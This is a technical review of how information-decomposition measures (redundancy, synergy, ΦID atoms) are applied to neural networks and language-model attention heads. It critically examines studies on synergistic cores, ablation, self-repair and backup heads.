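The proof for r works by counting the terms in which each atom appears. If three single sources each provide an atom, it appears in three of the terms I(Si;T), so it is added three times in the sum. Similarly, an atom that depends on three particular sources appears in three of the conditional terms.

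An advantage of r and v is that they can stay the same even when the decomposition is disputed. For the XOR source copy, the three versions given earlier range from one shared bit to a negative atom, but all three give r = 3/2 and v = 0. The next table compares r and v with the O-information for systems with three sources.

| System | Ω | r | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and sources are copies of one bit | 2 | 3 | 0 |
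| Target is the parity of three bits | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Target consists of three independent bits | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target is a shared bit plus the parity of three others | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| XOR source copy | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Unlike the O-information, r and v can distinguish the third system from the fourth. With only two sources, r and v always add up to 2, so together they provide no more information than the co-information as a share of the total. Both are 1 for the letter-and-XOR target and for the target with both digits, the two systems that made a redundancy function necessary. With any number of sources, r and v are averages and do not identify which neurons share information. Also, r does not distinguish information that requires two neurons from information that requires ten.

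Gutknecht and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier similar to the one Ehrlich and colleagues used. In its three five-neuron layers, r rose sharply during the first pass through the data and then mostly levelled off, though it kept rising in the third. Vulnerability fell during training. Later layers had higher redundancy and lower vulnerability than earlier ones. Gutknecht and colleagues suggest that later layers hold less information about the image and can use the spare capacity to store that information more redundantly. They conjecture that this makes the network more robust to small changes in the input.

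They also studied an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. The input, a photograph of a face, was also the target. Redundancy was higher in the reconstructing layers than in compressing layers of the same size. Within the range of 12 to 20 units, shrinking the narrow layer reduced redundancy and increased vulnerability. With 128 units, vulnerability was zero in every layer, up to numerical error.

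Gutknecht and colleagues get this zero because they treat the training images as the entire population, so information about the input is information about which training image it was. Identifying one of a million images takes 20 bits, and 128 units with eight levels each can hold up to 384 bits. Any 127 of them can easily be enough to identify the image, so no single unit is necessary for that. But they may not be enough to reconstruct it equally well, so the zero does not show that the autoencoder could lose a unit without harm.

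### Conflicting results about depth

The studies disagree about how information changes with depth:

| Study | What it measured | Later layers compared with earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Clauw and colleagues | O-information of selected groups | More synergy |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Representational complexity | Fewer neurons needed together |
| Gutknecht and colleagues | r and v about the label | More redundancy, less vulnerability |
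| Proca and colleagues | Pairs, logic gates with dropout | More redundancy |

The first three studies used MNIST classifiers, so the task alone does not explain the conflict. Clauw and colleagues looked for the most extreme groups among 20 neurons and counted dependence unrelated to the label, while Ehrlich and Gutknecht and their colleagues used every neuron in five-neuron layers and counted only label information. The latter two studies provide better evidence about where label information is located in a network, but they are not fully independent because they share several authors and nearly the same architecture. Proca and colleagues call their comparison of layers preliminary and note that they did not control for layer size.

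The results from the Shannon invariants also do not fully match the 2017 finding that neurons first learn redundant information and then specialise. In the last five-neuron layer of the classifier, redundancy kept rising late in training. Generative networks may develop differently from classifiers, but comparing averages over pairs with averages over whole layers is not enough to tell.

### Neurons trained on an atom

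These studies all decompose a network during or after ordinary training. Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach*, instead proposed using the atoms to specify what a neuron should do. Makkeh and colleagues put this into practice in *A general framework for interpretable neural learning*, with networks they call infomorphic.

An infomorphic neuron has two classes of input, modelled on those of certain cells in the cortex. The receptive input, R, carries the data to be processed, and the contextual input, C, carries guidance such as the correct label. The neuron computes a separate weighted sum for each class, and the two sums determine the probability that its output Y is high or low. Here the inputs are the sources and the neuron's own output is the target:

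```
H(Y) = Unq(R) + Unq(C) + Red + Syn + H(Y|R,C)
```

The last term is randomness that the inputs don't explain. A goal function assigns a weight to each of the five terms, and the neuron adjusts its input weights by gradient ascent to increase the weighted sum. For supervised learning, the intuitive goal is high redundancy, because the neuron's output should carry the information that the data and the label share. A neuron whose output should carry information missing from the context would instead maximise the unique information of its receptive input. Makkeh and colleagues used suitable goals to train networks on supervised, unsupervised and memory tasks. They describe these networks as relatively simple and the results as a proof of principle.

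This reverses the usual problem of interpretation, because the researcher knows each neuron's goal from the start and does not have to infer it from recorded activations. Successful training also shows that a neuron can use the atom to find useful behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the atom measures shared information correctly. For example, let a neuron copy one bit of its receptive input, and let the label match that bit to varying degrees:

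| How often the label matches the copied bit | Redundancy, shared exclusions | Redundancy, BROJA | Co-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time, by chance | 0.415 | 0 | 0 |
| Three times in four | 0.557 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.415 bits for an unrelated label are hard to accept as a measurement, but they do little harm in a training goal here, because the neuron still scores higher if it switches to a bit that matches the label more often. All three columns rank the bits in the same order, and a training goal only has to rank the available behaviours correctly. A claim about how much information two components share, however, depends on the value itself. The last column can be computed without a redundancy function, and Kay used a goal function built from co-information and conditional mutual information in 1994.

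## Findings on attention heads in language models

Two recent studies of language models decompose the information that pairs of attention heads carry about their own activity one token later, whereas the studies of small networks mostly decomposed the information that neurons carry about a label. The atoms describe how the heads' activity persists and changes as the model generates text. The calculation does not use the model's answer, so high synergy does not mean that two heads jointly determine the output.

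### Sixteen atoms for two heads

Let A and B be the recorded activity of two heads at one token, and A′ and B′ their activity at the next. The present values predict the next ones to the extent of the time-delayed mutual information:

```
I(A,B ; A′,B′)
```

Ordinary PID would treat the pair (A′,B′) as a single target and return four atoms. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) also distinguishes how the future pair holds the information. At each of the two moments, the information can be redundant, unique to A, unique to B or synergistic, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. For example, information that only A holds now but both heads hold at the next token belongs to a unique-to-redundant atom.

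The head-level studies use two of the sixteen atoms. Redundancy-to-redundancy (Red→Red) is information available from either head alone, both at the current token and at the next. Synergy-to-synergy (Syn→Syn) is information available at both tokens only from the two heads together. Suppose each head outputs a random bit at every token, and the only constraint is that equal bits stay equal and different bits stay different. Neither bit alone predicts anything, but together they predict whether the next two will match, which is 1 bit of Syn→Syn.

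ΦID needs a redundancy function that covers both moments. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, give a version based on MMI, which takes the smallest mutual information between any of the present groups and any of the future groups:

```
Red→Red = min{ I(A;A′), I(A;B′), I(B;A′), I(B;B′) }
```

The other atoms are found by the same kind of subtraction as in the redundancy lattice, but over the present and the future together. The sixteen atoms add up to the time-delayed mutual information.

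This version gives an odd result for heads that have nothing to do with each other. Let each of two unrelated heads keep its own random bit from token to token. The natural reading is 1 bit that stays unique to A and 1 bit that stays unique to B. The MMI rule gives these sixteen atoms instead:

| Now | Next: redundant | Next: unique to A | Next: unique to B | Next: synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
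| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unique to A | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unique to B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Synergistic | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The joint next state is a two-bit copy of the present one, and MMI assigns 1 bit of redundancy to it. Neither head predicts the other's next value, so this supposedly shared bit can only be about the future pair as a whole. The same argument with present and future exchanged gives the synergistic-to-redundant bit. Head A is now assigned 1 shared bit and 1 bit of its own, but it provides only 1 bit in total, so the subtraction gives an atom of −1 bit. There are four such negative atoms, so Syn→Syn must be 2 bits for all the atoms to sum to the correct total.

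More generally, this rule assigns two unrelated heads a Syn→Syn of twice the smaller of I(A;A′) and I(B;B′). If two bits are stable, whether they agree is also stable, and this can be determined only from both bits together. That could be used to defend the rule, but the stability comes entirely from each head's own persistence and needs no integration of information. The rule assigns the two stable bits twice the synergy of the pair that preserves only whether its bits agree.

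### A synergistic core in the middle layers

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied ΦID to the attention heads of models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They also applied it to the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks (the experts).

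The researchers wrote 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to inventing a sport for Mars. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt. The researchers recorded the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector at every token, which gave one time series per head and prompt. They computed Syn→Syn and Red→Red for every pair of heads and averaged the values over time and prompts.

Each head's pairwise synergy and redundancy values were averaged separately over all its pairs. The heads were then ranked once by synergy and once by redundancy. The difference between a head's two ranks is its score, called the synergy-redundancy rank, which is high for a head with relatively high synergy and relatively low redundancy.

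Averaged by layer, this score formed an inverted U in all the model families, with the middle layers ranked as synergistic and the early and late layers as redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region the synergistic core and the rest the redundant periphery. They connect this to earlier interpretability work in which early layers assemble tokens into words, middle layers do more abstract processing, and late layers prepare the next token.

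They also followed Pythia-1B, which has published checkpoints from its whole training. The inverted U was absent at the earliest steps, then emerged gradually and stabilised. This is good evidence that training produces the pattern in this model, rather than the transformer architecture alone, but it doesn't show which property of the heads' activity changes during training.

The method and the term "core" come from a 2022 study of the human brain by Luppi and colleagues. They used the same two atoms and found high synergy in regions involved in complex cognition and more redundancy in sensory and motor regions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also treat the heads as a network, with the atoms as connection strengths. They report that, as in the brain, the synergy network has short paths between its members (high global efficiency), while the redundancy network divides into separate clusters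 (high modularity).

### What the rank responds to

The choice of redundancy function affects all of these results, but the publications are inconsistent about which one was used. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues print the formula for I_min in their January study, while Riedl and Rosas, who co-wrote that study, say that it used MMI. Zhang and colleagues used the public ΦID software with MMI and a Gaussian estimator but label the MMI formula "I_min", so a confusion of names is one plausible explanation for the inconsistency. The two functions can differ here even for Gaussian data, because the target consists of two numbers. But they give the same value for the two-bit copy, so switching between them is unlikely to solve the problem with unrelated heads.

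If the study did use MMI, the score depends strongly on how persistent each norm is and how closely the two norms move together. The next table gives the atoms, in bits, for pairs of Gaussian time series. In the third row, the shared and unshared parts of the two norms are equally persistent.

| Correlation of each norm with its previous value | Relation between the two norms | Red→Red | Syn→Syn |
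|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Unrelated | 0 | 0.136 |
| 0.8 | Unrelated | 0 | 1.474 |
| 0.8 | Correlation of 0.9 | 0.527 | 0.947 |
| 0.8 | Identical | 0.737 | 0 |

Raising the persistence of two unrelated norms from 0.3 to 0.8 increases their synergy almost elevenfold. A layer could therefore look like a synergistic core because its heads have norms that change slowly and independently of one another. The outer layers could look redundant because many of their norms jump together, for instance at punctuation marks. This would also fit the Pythia result, since heads may become more persistent or more distinct from one another during training.

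The method itself could also produce the network patterns. If synergy is twice the smaller persistence, all persistent heads have strong synergistic connections to one another whatever they do, which makes paths short. Redundancy requires norms that move together, so it connects heads in clusters. The resemblance to the brain would then partly reflect how the method treats any set of persistent signals.

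One could test this by pairing head A's norms from one prompt with head B's norms from another. This pairing keeps each head's persistence but removes any interaction between the heads at a particular token. If the inverted U remained, persistence would be enough to explain it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report a null model of this kind.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using norms is a simplification. A head that moves the name "Mary" to the last token and later moves "John" there may have the same norm both times. The atoms cannot reflect such a change in content, although one would expect a model to integrate content.

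Averaging over pairs can also hide strong synergy among a few heads. If a head works closely with three others, its score is averaged over hundreds of pairs in which it does nothing special, so Riedl and Rosas describe the result as the density of pairwise synergy.

Subtracting ranks discards the amounts of synergy and redundancy. Suppose every head in a model has between 0.01 and 0.02 bits of synergy and between 1 and 2 bits of redundancy. Half of the heads may still have a positive score, and their layers would count as synergistic. The rank differences add up to zero across the heads of every model, trained or untrained, so the score cannot show that a model contains much synergy or that training increased it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also rescale each model's profile to run from 0 to 1 before comparing models, which makes small and large differences between layers look alike. The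 inverted U therefore describes the relative order of layers.

### Noise in the heads and training half of them

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the ranking identifies important heads. In one experiment, they progressively switched off heads, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the effect with that of five random orders. They gave the ablated model text written by the intact model so that errors could not accumulate. At each token, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the ablated model's next-token probabilities differed from the intact model's. In all four models, removing heads or experts in order of synergy changed the probabilities more than removing them at random.

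In a second experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, the most redundant heads or a random selection, then measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the synergistic heads and least when it was in the redundant ones. They took this as confirmation that synergy is fragile and redundancy provides backup.

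They use the same idea to reconcile their results with studies that removed middle layers with little loss of performance. In their view, those studies used tasks that need little integration of information. Their own 60 prompts include many tasks of this kind, such as naming the parts of speech in a sentence, so they could test the explanation directly by reporting the change in probabilities separately for each category. If the explanation is right, the change should be small on the easy prompts.

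Besides damaging heads, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only the more synergistic half of its heads, the more redundant half or a random half. In one version, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate written solutions from the OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset. In the other, reinforcement learning, it received rewards for its own answers to MATH training problems, over 5,000 steps with eight attempts per step. Each condition had five independent runs.

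| Training method | Synergistic half against random half | Synergistic half against redundant half |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Reinforcement learning | Hedges' g about 1.4 | Hedges' g about 5.0 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two means divided by the spread between runs, with a correction for small samples. A value of 5 means that the two sets of runs hardly overlap, but the gain in accuracy can still be small if the five runs in each condition end within a fraction of a percentage point of one another. With five runs per condition, a rough 95% interval extends from about 0 to 2.8 for the value of 1.4, and from about 2.5 to 7.5 for the value of 5.0. The advantage over the redundant half is well supported, while the advantage over random heads could be small. The results may mainly show that the redundant heads are a poor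 choice for training.

For each reinforcement-learning run, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report the best of six benchmark evaluations, at steps 2,500 to 5,000, which adds some uncertainty to the results. The best of six independent noisy measurements is on average 1.27 standard deviations too high. This bias cancels in comparisons if all conditions fluctuate equally, but it favours a condition whose accuracy varies more between checkpoints. Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so the real bias is probably smaller. Reporting the final checkpoint, or choosing the checkpoint on separate problems, would remove the bias.

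Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the difference between the training methods by citing evidence that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation and supervised training promotes memorisation. They suggest that memorised facts could be stored anywhere in the network. But the two methods also used different data, and five runs without a significant difference do not show that the three halves are equivalent. Training with both methods on the same problems, then testing on unfamiliar kinds of problem, would test the explanation more directly.

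Depth is a confound in all of these experiments. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the randomly selected heads come from the whole network. The results therefore show that the middle layers are sensitive to noise and respond well to reinforcement learning, but not that synergy is the reason. Comparing the most and least synergistic heads within the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

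### The same two atoms during mathematical reasoning

A March 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues is close to a replication by a different group. They used the same two atoms and the same norms, but recorded them while models solved 10 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They call Syn→Syn the composition score and Red→Red the preservation score. A head's orientation is its composition score minus its preservation score, in the original units. A positive orientation therefore means that the head's composition score is the larger of the two, which a positive difference in ranks would not establish.

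In Qwen3-8B, composition-oriented heads were again concentrated in the middle layers. The other models matched this less well:

| Model | Where composition-oriented heads appear |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Early to middle layers |
| Qwen3-14B | A broad early-to-middle range |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alternating with preservation-oriented heads across intermediate layers |
| Gemma3-12B | A broader and noisier inner region |

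Zhang and colleagues mark the expected layer pattern as present in every model. They argue that the pattern requires only an inner region, wherever it lies. This makes the claim hard to refute, because almost any profile that does not peak in the first or last layers would count as support.

The profile also depends on which outputs one measures. Besides attention heads, each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each token separately. When Zhang and colleagues used the norms of the MLP outputs alone, the main model's profile changed gradually from preservation in early layers to composition in later intermediate ones. Adding the attention output to the MLP output before taking the norm gave a sharper peak in the intermediate-to-late layers.

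Their best evidence about the middle layers comes from a classifier test that doesn't use ΦID. They built word sequences with the same pattern from two vocabularies that share no words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a simple classifier to recognise the pattern from what a layer adds to the model's representation of one vocabulary, then tested it on the other. The classifier transferred best in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to recover, so these layers seem to represent the pattern separately from the words. This agrees with the composition scores about depth, but it doesn't show that individual heads with high Syn→Syn do the abstracting.

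Zhang and colleagues also removed heads cumulatively, excluding those in the first and last layers. In Gemma3-12B, GSM8K accuracy fell most when they removed composition-oriented heads first, less with random heads and least with preservation-oriented heads. They report a similar order for the other models, although composition-first removal was only "typically" worse than random removal. The agreement with the January study suggests that the ranking is useful for finding sensitive heads. Since both groups recorded the same norms and used the same two atoms, this agreement does not address the objection that persistence may drive the ranking. Zhang and colleagues are more modest in one respect, as they use the atoms as operational tools and reject any biological equivalence between models and brains.

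### Other meanings of "synergy"

Some head-level studies use the word "synergy" for quantities that are not atoms of a partial information decomposition. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) treats each head as a player in a cooperative game and defines the value of a group of heads as the joint entropy of their outputs. The Harsanyi dividend is the part of this value that no smaller group accounts for. It equals the mutual information for two heads and is an interaction information for three. The calculation has no target variable, so it measures how the heads depend on one another, not the information they carry about the model's answer.

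Bouchaffra recorded which token received each head's highest attention weight on 500 GSM8K examples. In the first layer of BERT, an older language model, almost every pair of heads had a dividend of 6.215. This is the natural logarithm of 500, to three decimals, which points to a ceiling set by the sample size. If each head produces a different output for every example, each entropy equals ln 500, and so does the joint entropy:

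```
I(head 1; head 2) = ln 500 + ln 500 − ln 500 = 6.2146
```

Any two heads would reach this value, even if their functions were unrelated. Bouchaffra attributes the slightly lower value of 6.204 for some pairs to sampling noise. The same value also results if four pairs of examples happen to share an output for one of the heads.

The same ceiling accounts for the main result, that all dividends for three heads were negative, which Bouchaffra interprets as higher-order redundancy. The published dividend for heads 0, 1 and 2 of GPT-2's first layer is −5.403. Saturation would produce exactly this value if head 1, whose output varies less, had an entropy of 5.403, and heads 0 and 2, every pair and the whole triple were at the ceiling of ln 500. The value is therefore not evidence that the heads have redundant functions.

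Bouchaffra used single-head and pairwise dividends to prune GPT-2. Removing the 20% of heads with the lowest scores raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing random heads raised it to about 38.0, although random pruning was sometimes better when at most 12% of heads were removed. If the other heads are at the ceiling, a head's mutual information with each of them equals its own entropy, so the score ranks heads by how much their attention varies between examples. That can be a reasonable pruning rule, but its success is weak evidence about synergy.

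In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about images. They run each head with the image tokens masked by noise, with the text tokens masked, with both masked and with neither. They compare the head's output vectors by cosine similarity, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The visual score is how much closer the output is to the normal output when only the text is masked than when both are masked. The language score is the same measure with only the image masked. The synergy score is what remains of the total change after subtracting these two scores, though Qin and colleagues say it "is not the true synergy measure".

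This score also doesn't determine which heads they call synergy heads. They first remove heads with little effect, then label those with an unusually large visual or language share, and assign the rest to synergy. Suppose a head's normal output is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, one from the image and one from the text, and masking either input removes its vector. Suppose also that the output with both inputs masked is perpendicular to the normal output. The head's visual and language scores are then both 0.354 and the total is 0.5, so its synergy score is −0.207. If the image and the text each produce the full output alone, the score is −0.5. Both heads are evenly balanced between image and text and would normally count as synergy heads, although the first only adds its inputs and the second is completely redundant.

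Qin and colleagues found that models tend to make false statements about an image when the visual and language shares in these heads depart from their usual balance. Their method rescales the contributions of image and text tokens to restore that balance, and they report fewer such errors in several models. The balance may be useful for controlling errors, but "mixed heads" would describe the category better.

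### Synergy as a criterion for emergence

Researchers call an ability emergent when the whole seems to do more than its parts, but they may mean an interaction between heads, a gain from combining agents, or a person and a model succeeding together. Partly because of these different uses, Riedl and Rosas want claims of emergence to rest on information decomposition. They propose a single condition for all these cases, that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. This condition does not depend on how a benchmark is scored, whereas the sudden appearance of an ability as models grow can be an artefact of the scoring.

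They give three tests, proposed in earlier work, for systems that change over time:

- **Emergence capacity:** a pair of parts has positive synergy about its own joint future. The median over all pairs describes the system.
- **Unique information:** a feature V of the whole system provides information about the future that no individual part provides.
- **Practical criterion:** V predicts its own next value better than the parts do in total.

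The last test uses only ordinary mutual information. With V′ for the next value of V, it requires a positive value of

```
Ψ = I(V;V′) − sum over k of  I(Xk;V′)
```

where Xk is the present state of part k. Applying the tests to pairs of binary heads shows how much the verdict depends on the details. The feature V is either the state of both bits or only whether they agree.

| Behaviour of the two bits | Synergy, MMI | Synergy, BROJA | Ψ, both bits | Ψ, agreement |
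|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their agreement persists | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated, each persists | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Identical and persistent | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The unrelated bits pass the capacity test under MMI and fail it under BROJA. They also pass the practical test if the feature V is whether the two bits agree, because neither bit alone predicts V. Riedl and Rosas warn that in this case, where the sum over the parts is zero, a positive Ψ reflects the choice of feature and not synergy. They also call a negative Ψ inconclusive, because Ψ subtracts information more than once when several parts share it.

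The criterion is therefore precise only after someone has chosen the parts, the target, the time step and the redundancy function. Riedl and Rosas accept this, but argue that the vocabulary is useful even when a full calculation is impossible, because it shows what simpler tests leave out. The vocabulary is a reasonable guide to designing experiments. But the proposal is meant to settle disputes such as whether a model shows emergence, and two groups that disagree about this could both be right under their own definitions.

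Riedl and Rosas present the synergistic core as one of three worked examples, and credit the work on it with detecting synergy, locating it, establishing its causal role and using it to control performance. The example doesn't meet their own condition that the target be an outcome relevant to the task, because its target is the next norms of two heads. A claim of emergence would need a target such as the model's answer or its correctness on problems that require combining several facts.

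Their reporting guidelines point to further gaps. The guidelines call for a null model that preserves each time series' dependence on its own past, a second time step, the total information alongside the balance of synergy and redundancy, and a check of the whole calculation on systems with known atoms. One of these systems contains only unique information, and is included because MMI and BROJA disagree about it. The guidelines also call for a second redundancy measure, from a different family, that can disagree with the first. I_min would be a weak choice beside MMI because the two agree on the two-bit copy.

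Another of their examples, Riedl's experiment with groups of language-model agents, comes closer to these standards and includes an additional null model. Groups of ten agents proposed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. Random assignment determined whether the agents received plain instructions, individual personas, or personas and a request to think about what the others might do. The capacity and practical tests were positive after bias correction. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted a group's success, but their interaction did. If attention heads behave similarly, searching for the most synergistic ones would be the wrong way to explain performance.

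Riedl and Rosas also predict that written step-by-step reasoning in language models spreads integration over many tokens, so a reasoning model should have less synergy at each step than its base model. They suggest checking this with the synergy-redundancy rank, but the rank cannot show the difference because its average over all heads is zero in both models. Testing the prediction requires measuring synergy in bits and controlling for how persistent the heads are in each model.

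## What the atoms do and do not predict about ablation

The atoms describe how activations vary while the network runs normally, but an ablation can put the network into a state that it never normally enters, so the atoms may not predict the damage. Researchers often use them to predict it. They expect a network to survive the loss of one of two redundant components, because the other serves as a backup, and to fail only when it loses both. If the components are synergistic, they expect the loss of either one to cause failure, because neither is useful alone. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues interpreted their noise experiment on attention heads in this way, and the lesions that Proca and colleagues made in small networks can be interpreted similarly.

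### Three networks with the same atoms

Suppose two heads help a model choose between "Mary" and "John", which are correct equally often. Each head outputs +1 for Mary and −1 for John. Both heads and the model's final answer are always right. At least three different networks could behave like this. The table gives their accuracy after a researcher sets one or both heads to zero, assuming the model guesses when the later layers receive a zero.

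| Network | Without head 1 | Without head 2 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers read only head 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Later layers add both outputs and use the sign of the sum | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Head 2 copies head 1, and later layers read only head 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Without ablation, all three networks produce the same data: two values of +1 with the answer "Mary", or two values of −1 with the answer "John". Their joint distributions are therefore identical, so any given redundancy function must assign them the same atoms. BROJA, MMI and shared exclusions all give 1 bit of redundancy and nothing else, yet the heads back each other up only in the second network. More prompts would not distinguish the networks, because they would only repeat the same two cases.

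The problem in the third network could realistically arise in transformers, where later heads often use the output of earlier heads. Two heads in such a chain share information because one depends on the other, so the model may fail if either is removed.

Synergy doesn't reliably predict the effect of ablation either. Suppose the two heads output independent, equally likely values of +1 or −1, and the answer depends on whether they agree. The heads then have 1 bit of synergy about the answer. If the later layers multiply the two outputs, removing either head reduces accuracy to chance. But if a third head makes the same comparison directly from the prompt, and the later layers read only that head, removing the first two changes nothing, although their synergy is still 1 bit.

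Redundancy also ignores the direction a component pushes the output. Suppose one head raises the logit of the correct name by 2 and another lowers it by 1. Each head's output identifies the correct name, so the two are redundant, but removing the first head hurts the model and removing the second helps it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes both kinds of head in GPT-2 small. Name mover heads copy the correct name to the output, and negative name mover heads lower its logit.

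### A backup that stays silent

The opposite error is also possible, because a component can be a backup without having any redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give a toy model in which u is a signal from the input, x is the main component and f is the backup:

```
y = x + f(x,u)

f(x,u) = 0   if x = u
f(x,u) = u   otherwise
```

In the intact model x always equals u, so f is always zero and carries no information. If u is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the decomposition assigns 1 bit of unique information to x and none to f. Setting x to zero makes f equal to u and leaves the output unchanged, whereas the common reading would predict that the output is lost without x.

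Unlimited data from the intact model could not distinguish this backup from a useless component that always outputs zero. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They construct a model in which a backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same effect on the output when that activation changes slightly, and the same effect when ablated alone. No score based on these three quantities can tell the two components apart, yet only the backup matters once the main component is gone. Finding backups therefore requires removing the main component first and then measuring the others.

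A researcher could apply PID in the same way, by ablating x, recording the activations again and decomposing them. This would show that f now has 1 bit of information about the output. But x and f never carry the bit at the same time, so neither decomposition contains any redundancy between them.

### The Hydra effect

Real models compensate for ablations. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the logit of the most likely next token when nothing else changes. The total effect is how much ablating the layer lowers that logit when all later layers can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect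 it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of their input.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues replaced one layer's output at the last token with outputs from 15 other prompts. They then measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed. They found two responses:

- A later attention layer contributed more to the favoured token. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 took over part of its effect.
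- Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the favoured token, lowered it less.

In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relation was closest for attention layer 23 of 32, whose direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later response. Almost all of that response came from the MLPs.

McGrath and colleagues named the first response the Hydra effect. Their model was trained without dropout, so compensation does not require it. Dropout did, however, increase redundancy in the logic-gate networks of Proca and colleagues.

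Only the Hydra effect resembles one component taking over another's function. In the MLP response, the output recovers because the MLP suppresses it less, which doesn't require another copy of the lost signal. An attention layer and an MLP that suppresses it may well have high redundancy, since both vary with the favoured token. A researcher could therefore correctly predict from high redundancy that the model will withstand the ablation, but be wrong about the mechanism.

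*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended the finding to individual heads, several model families and ordinary training text. Compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the ablated head's original effect. An atom averages over prompts, so a single value for a pair of heads cannot predict compensation on a particular prompt.

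### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known backup heads belong to the circuit for indirect object identification, the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* reported that backup name mover heads, which do not normally move the correct name to the output, do so when the regular name movers are missing. Gong and colleagues measured this for the circuit's three name movers and eight backups.

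| Quantity | Intact model | Without the three name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, correct name minus other name | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Direct contribution of the eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |

Removing the three heads that supply most of the answer lowered the logit difference by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups' response causes part of the recovery.

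As a group, the backups contribute 0.57 even in the intact model, and some may not be backups at all. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ablated each head by replacing its output with the output from a prompt in which no name repeats, and compared the effects with and without the name movers. A positive number means the head supports the correct name.

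| Head | Effect with name movers | Effect without them |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Layer 11, head 2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Two others gained 0.10 and 0.07. But the effect of three of the heads that most resemble name movers changed by at most 0.02. These three seem to work alongside the name movers without reacting to their loss. The first head in the table is closer to the silent backup, and the second changes from opposing the correct name to supporting it.

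Gong and colleagues turned the comparison into a search method that scores each head by how much its ablation effect grows once the name movers are gone. A documented backup outranked another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed 16 other trios of heads that matched the name movers in depth, damage and overall change to the output, the figure fell to about 40%, so the response depends on which heads are missing, not only on the amount of damage.

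Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 further tests on four kinds of mechanism, the rank correlation between the score and separately measured compensation was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. So even a score built from ablations is a poor predictor of how much each head will compensate.

### Opposition that an ablation releases

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that compensating components wake up after damage. They asked four language models to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this core, Ahmad and colleagues varied its signal by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation, at −1 it has the activation from the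 partner statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. Within this range, the contribution E of a later component to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line:

```
E(λ) = own + γ · λ
```

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. For example, if own is 1 and γ is −3, it contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 at λ = 0 and 4 at λ = −1. The component follows the same rule at all three values of λ, but someone who compared only the intact model with an ablated one might conclude that a dormant component had switched on.

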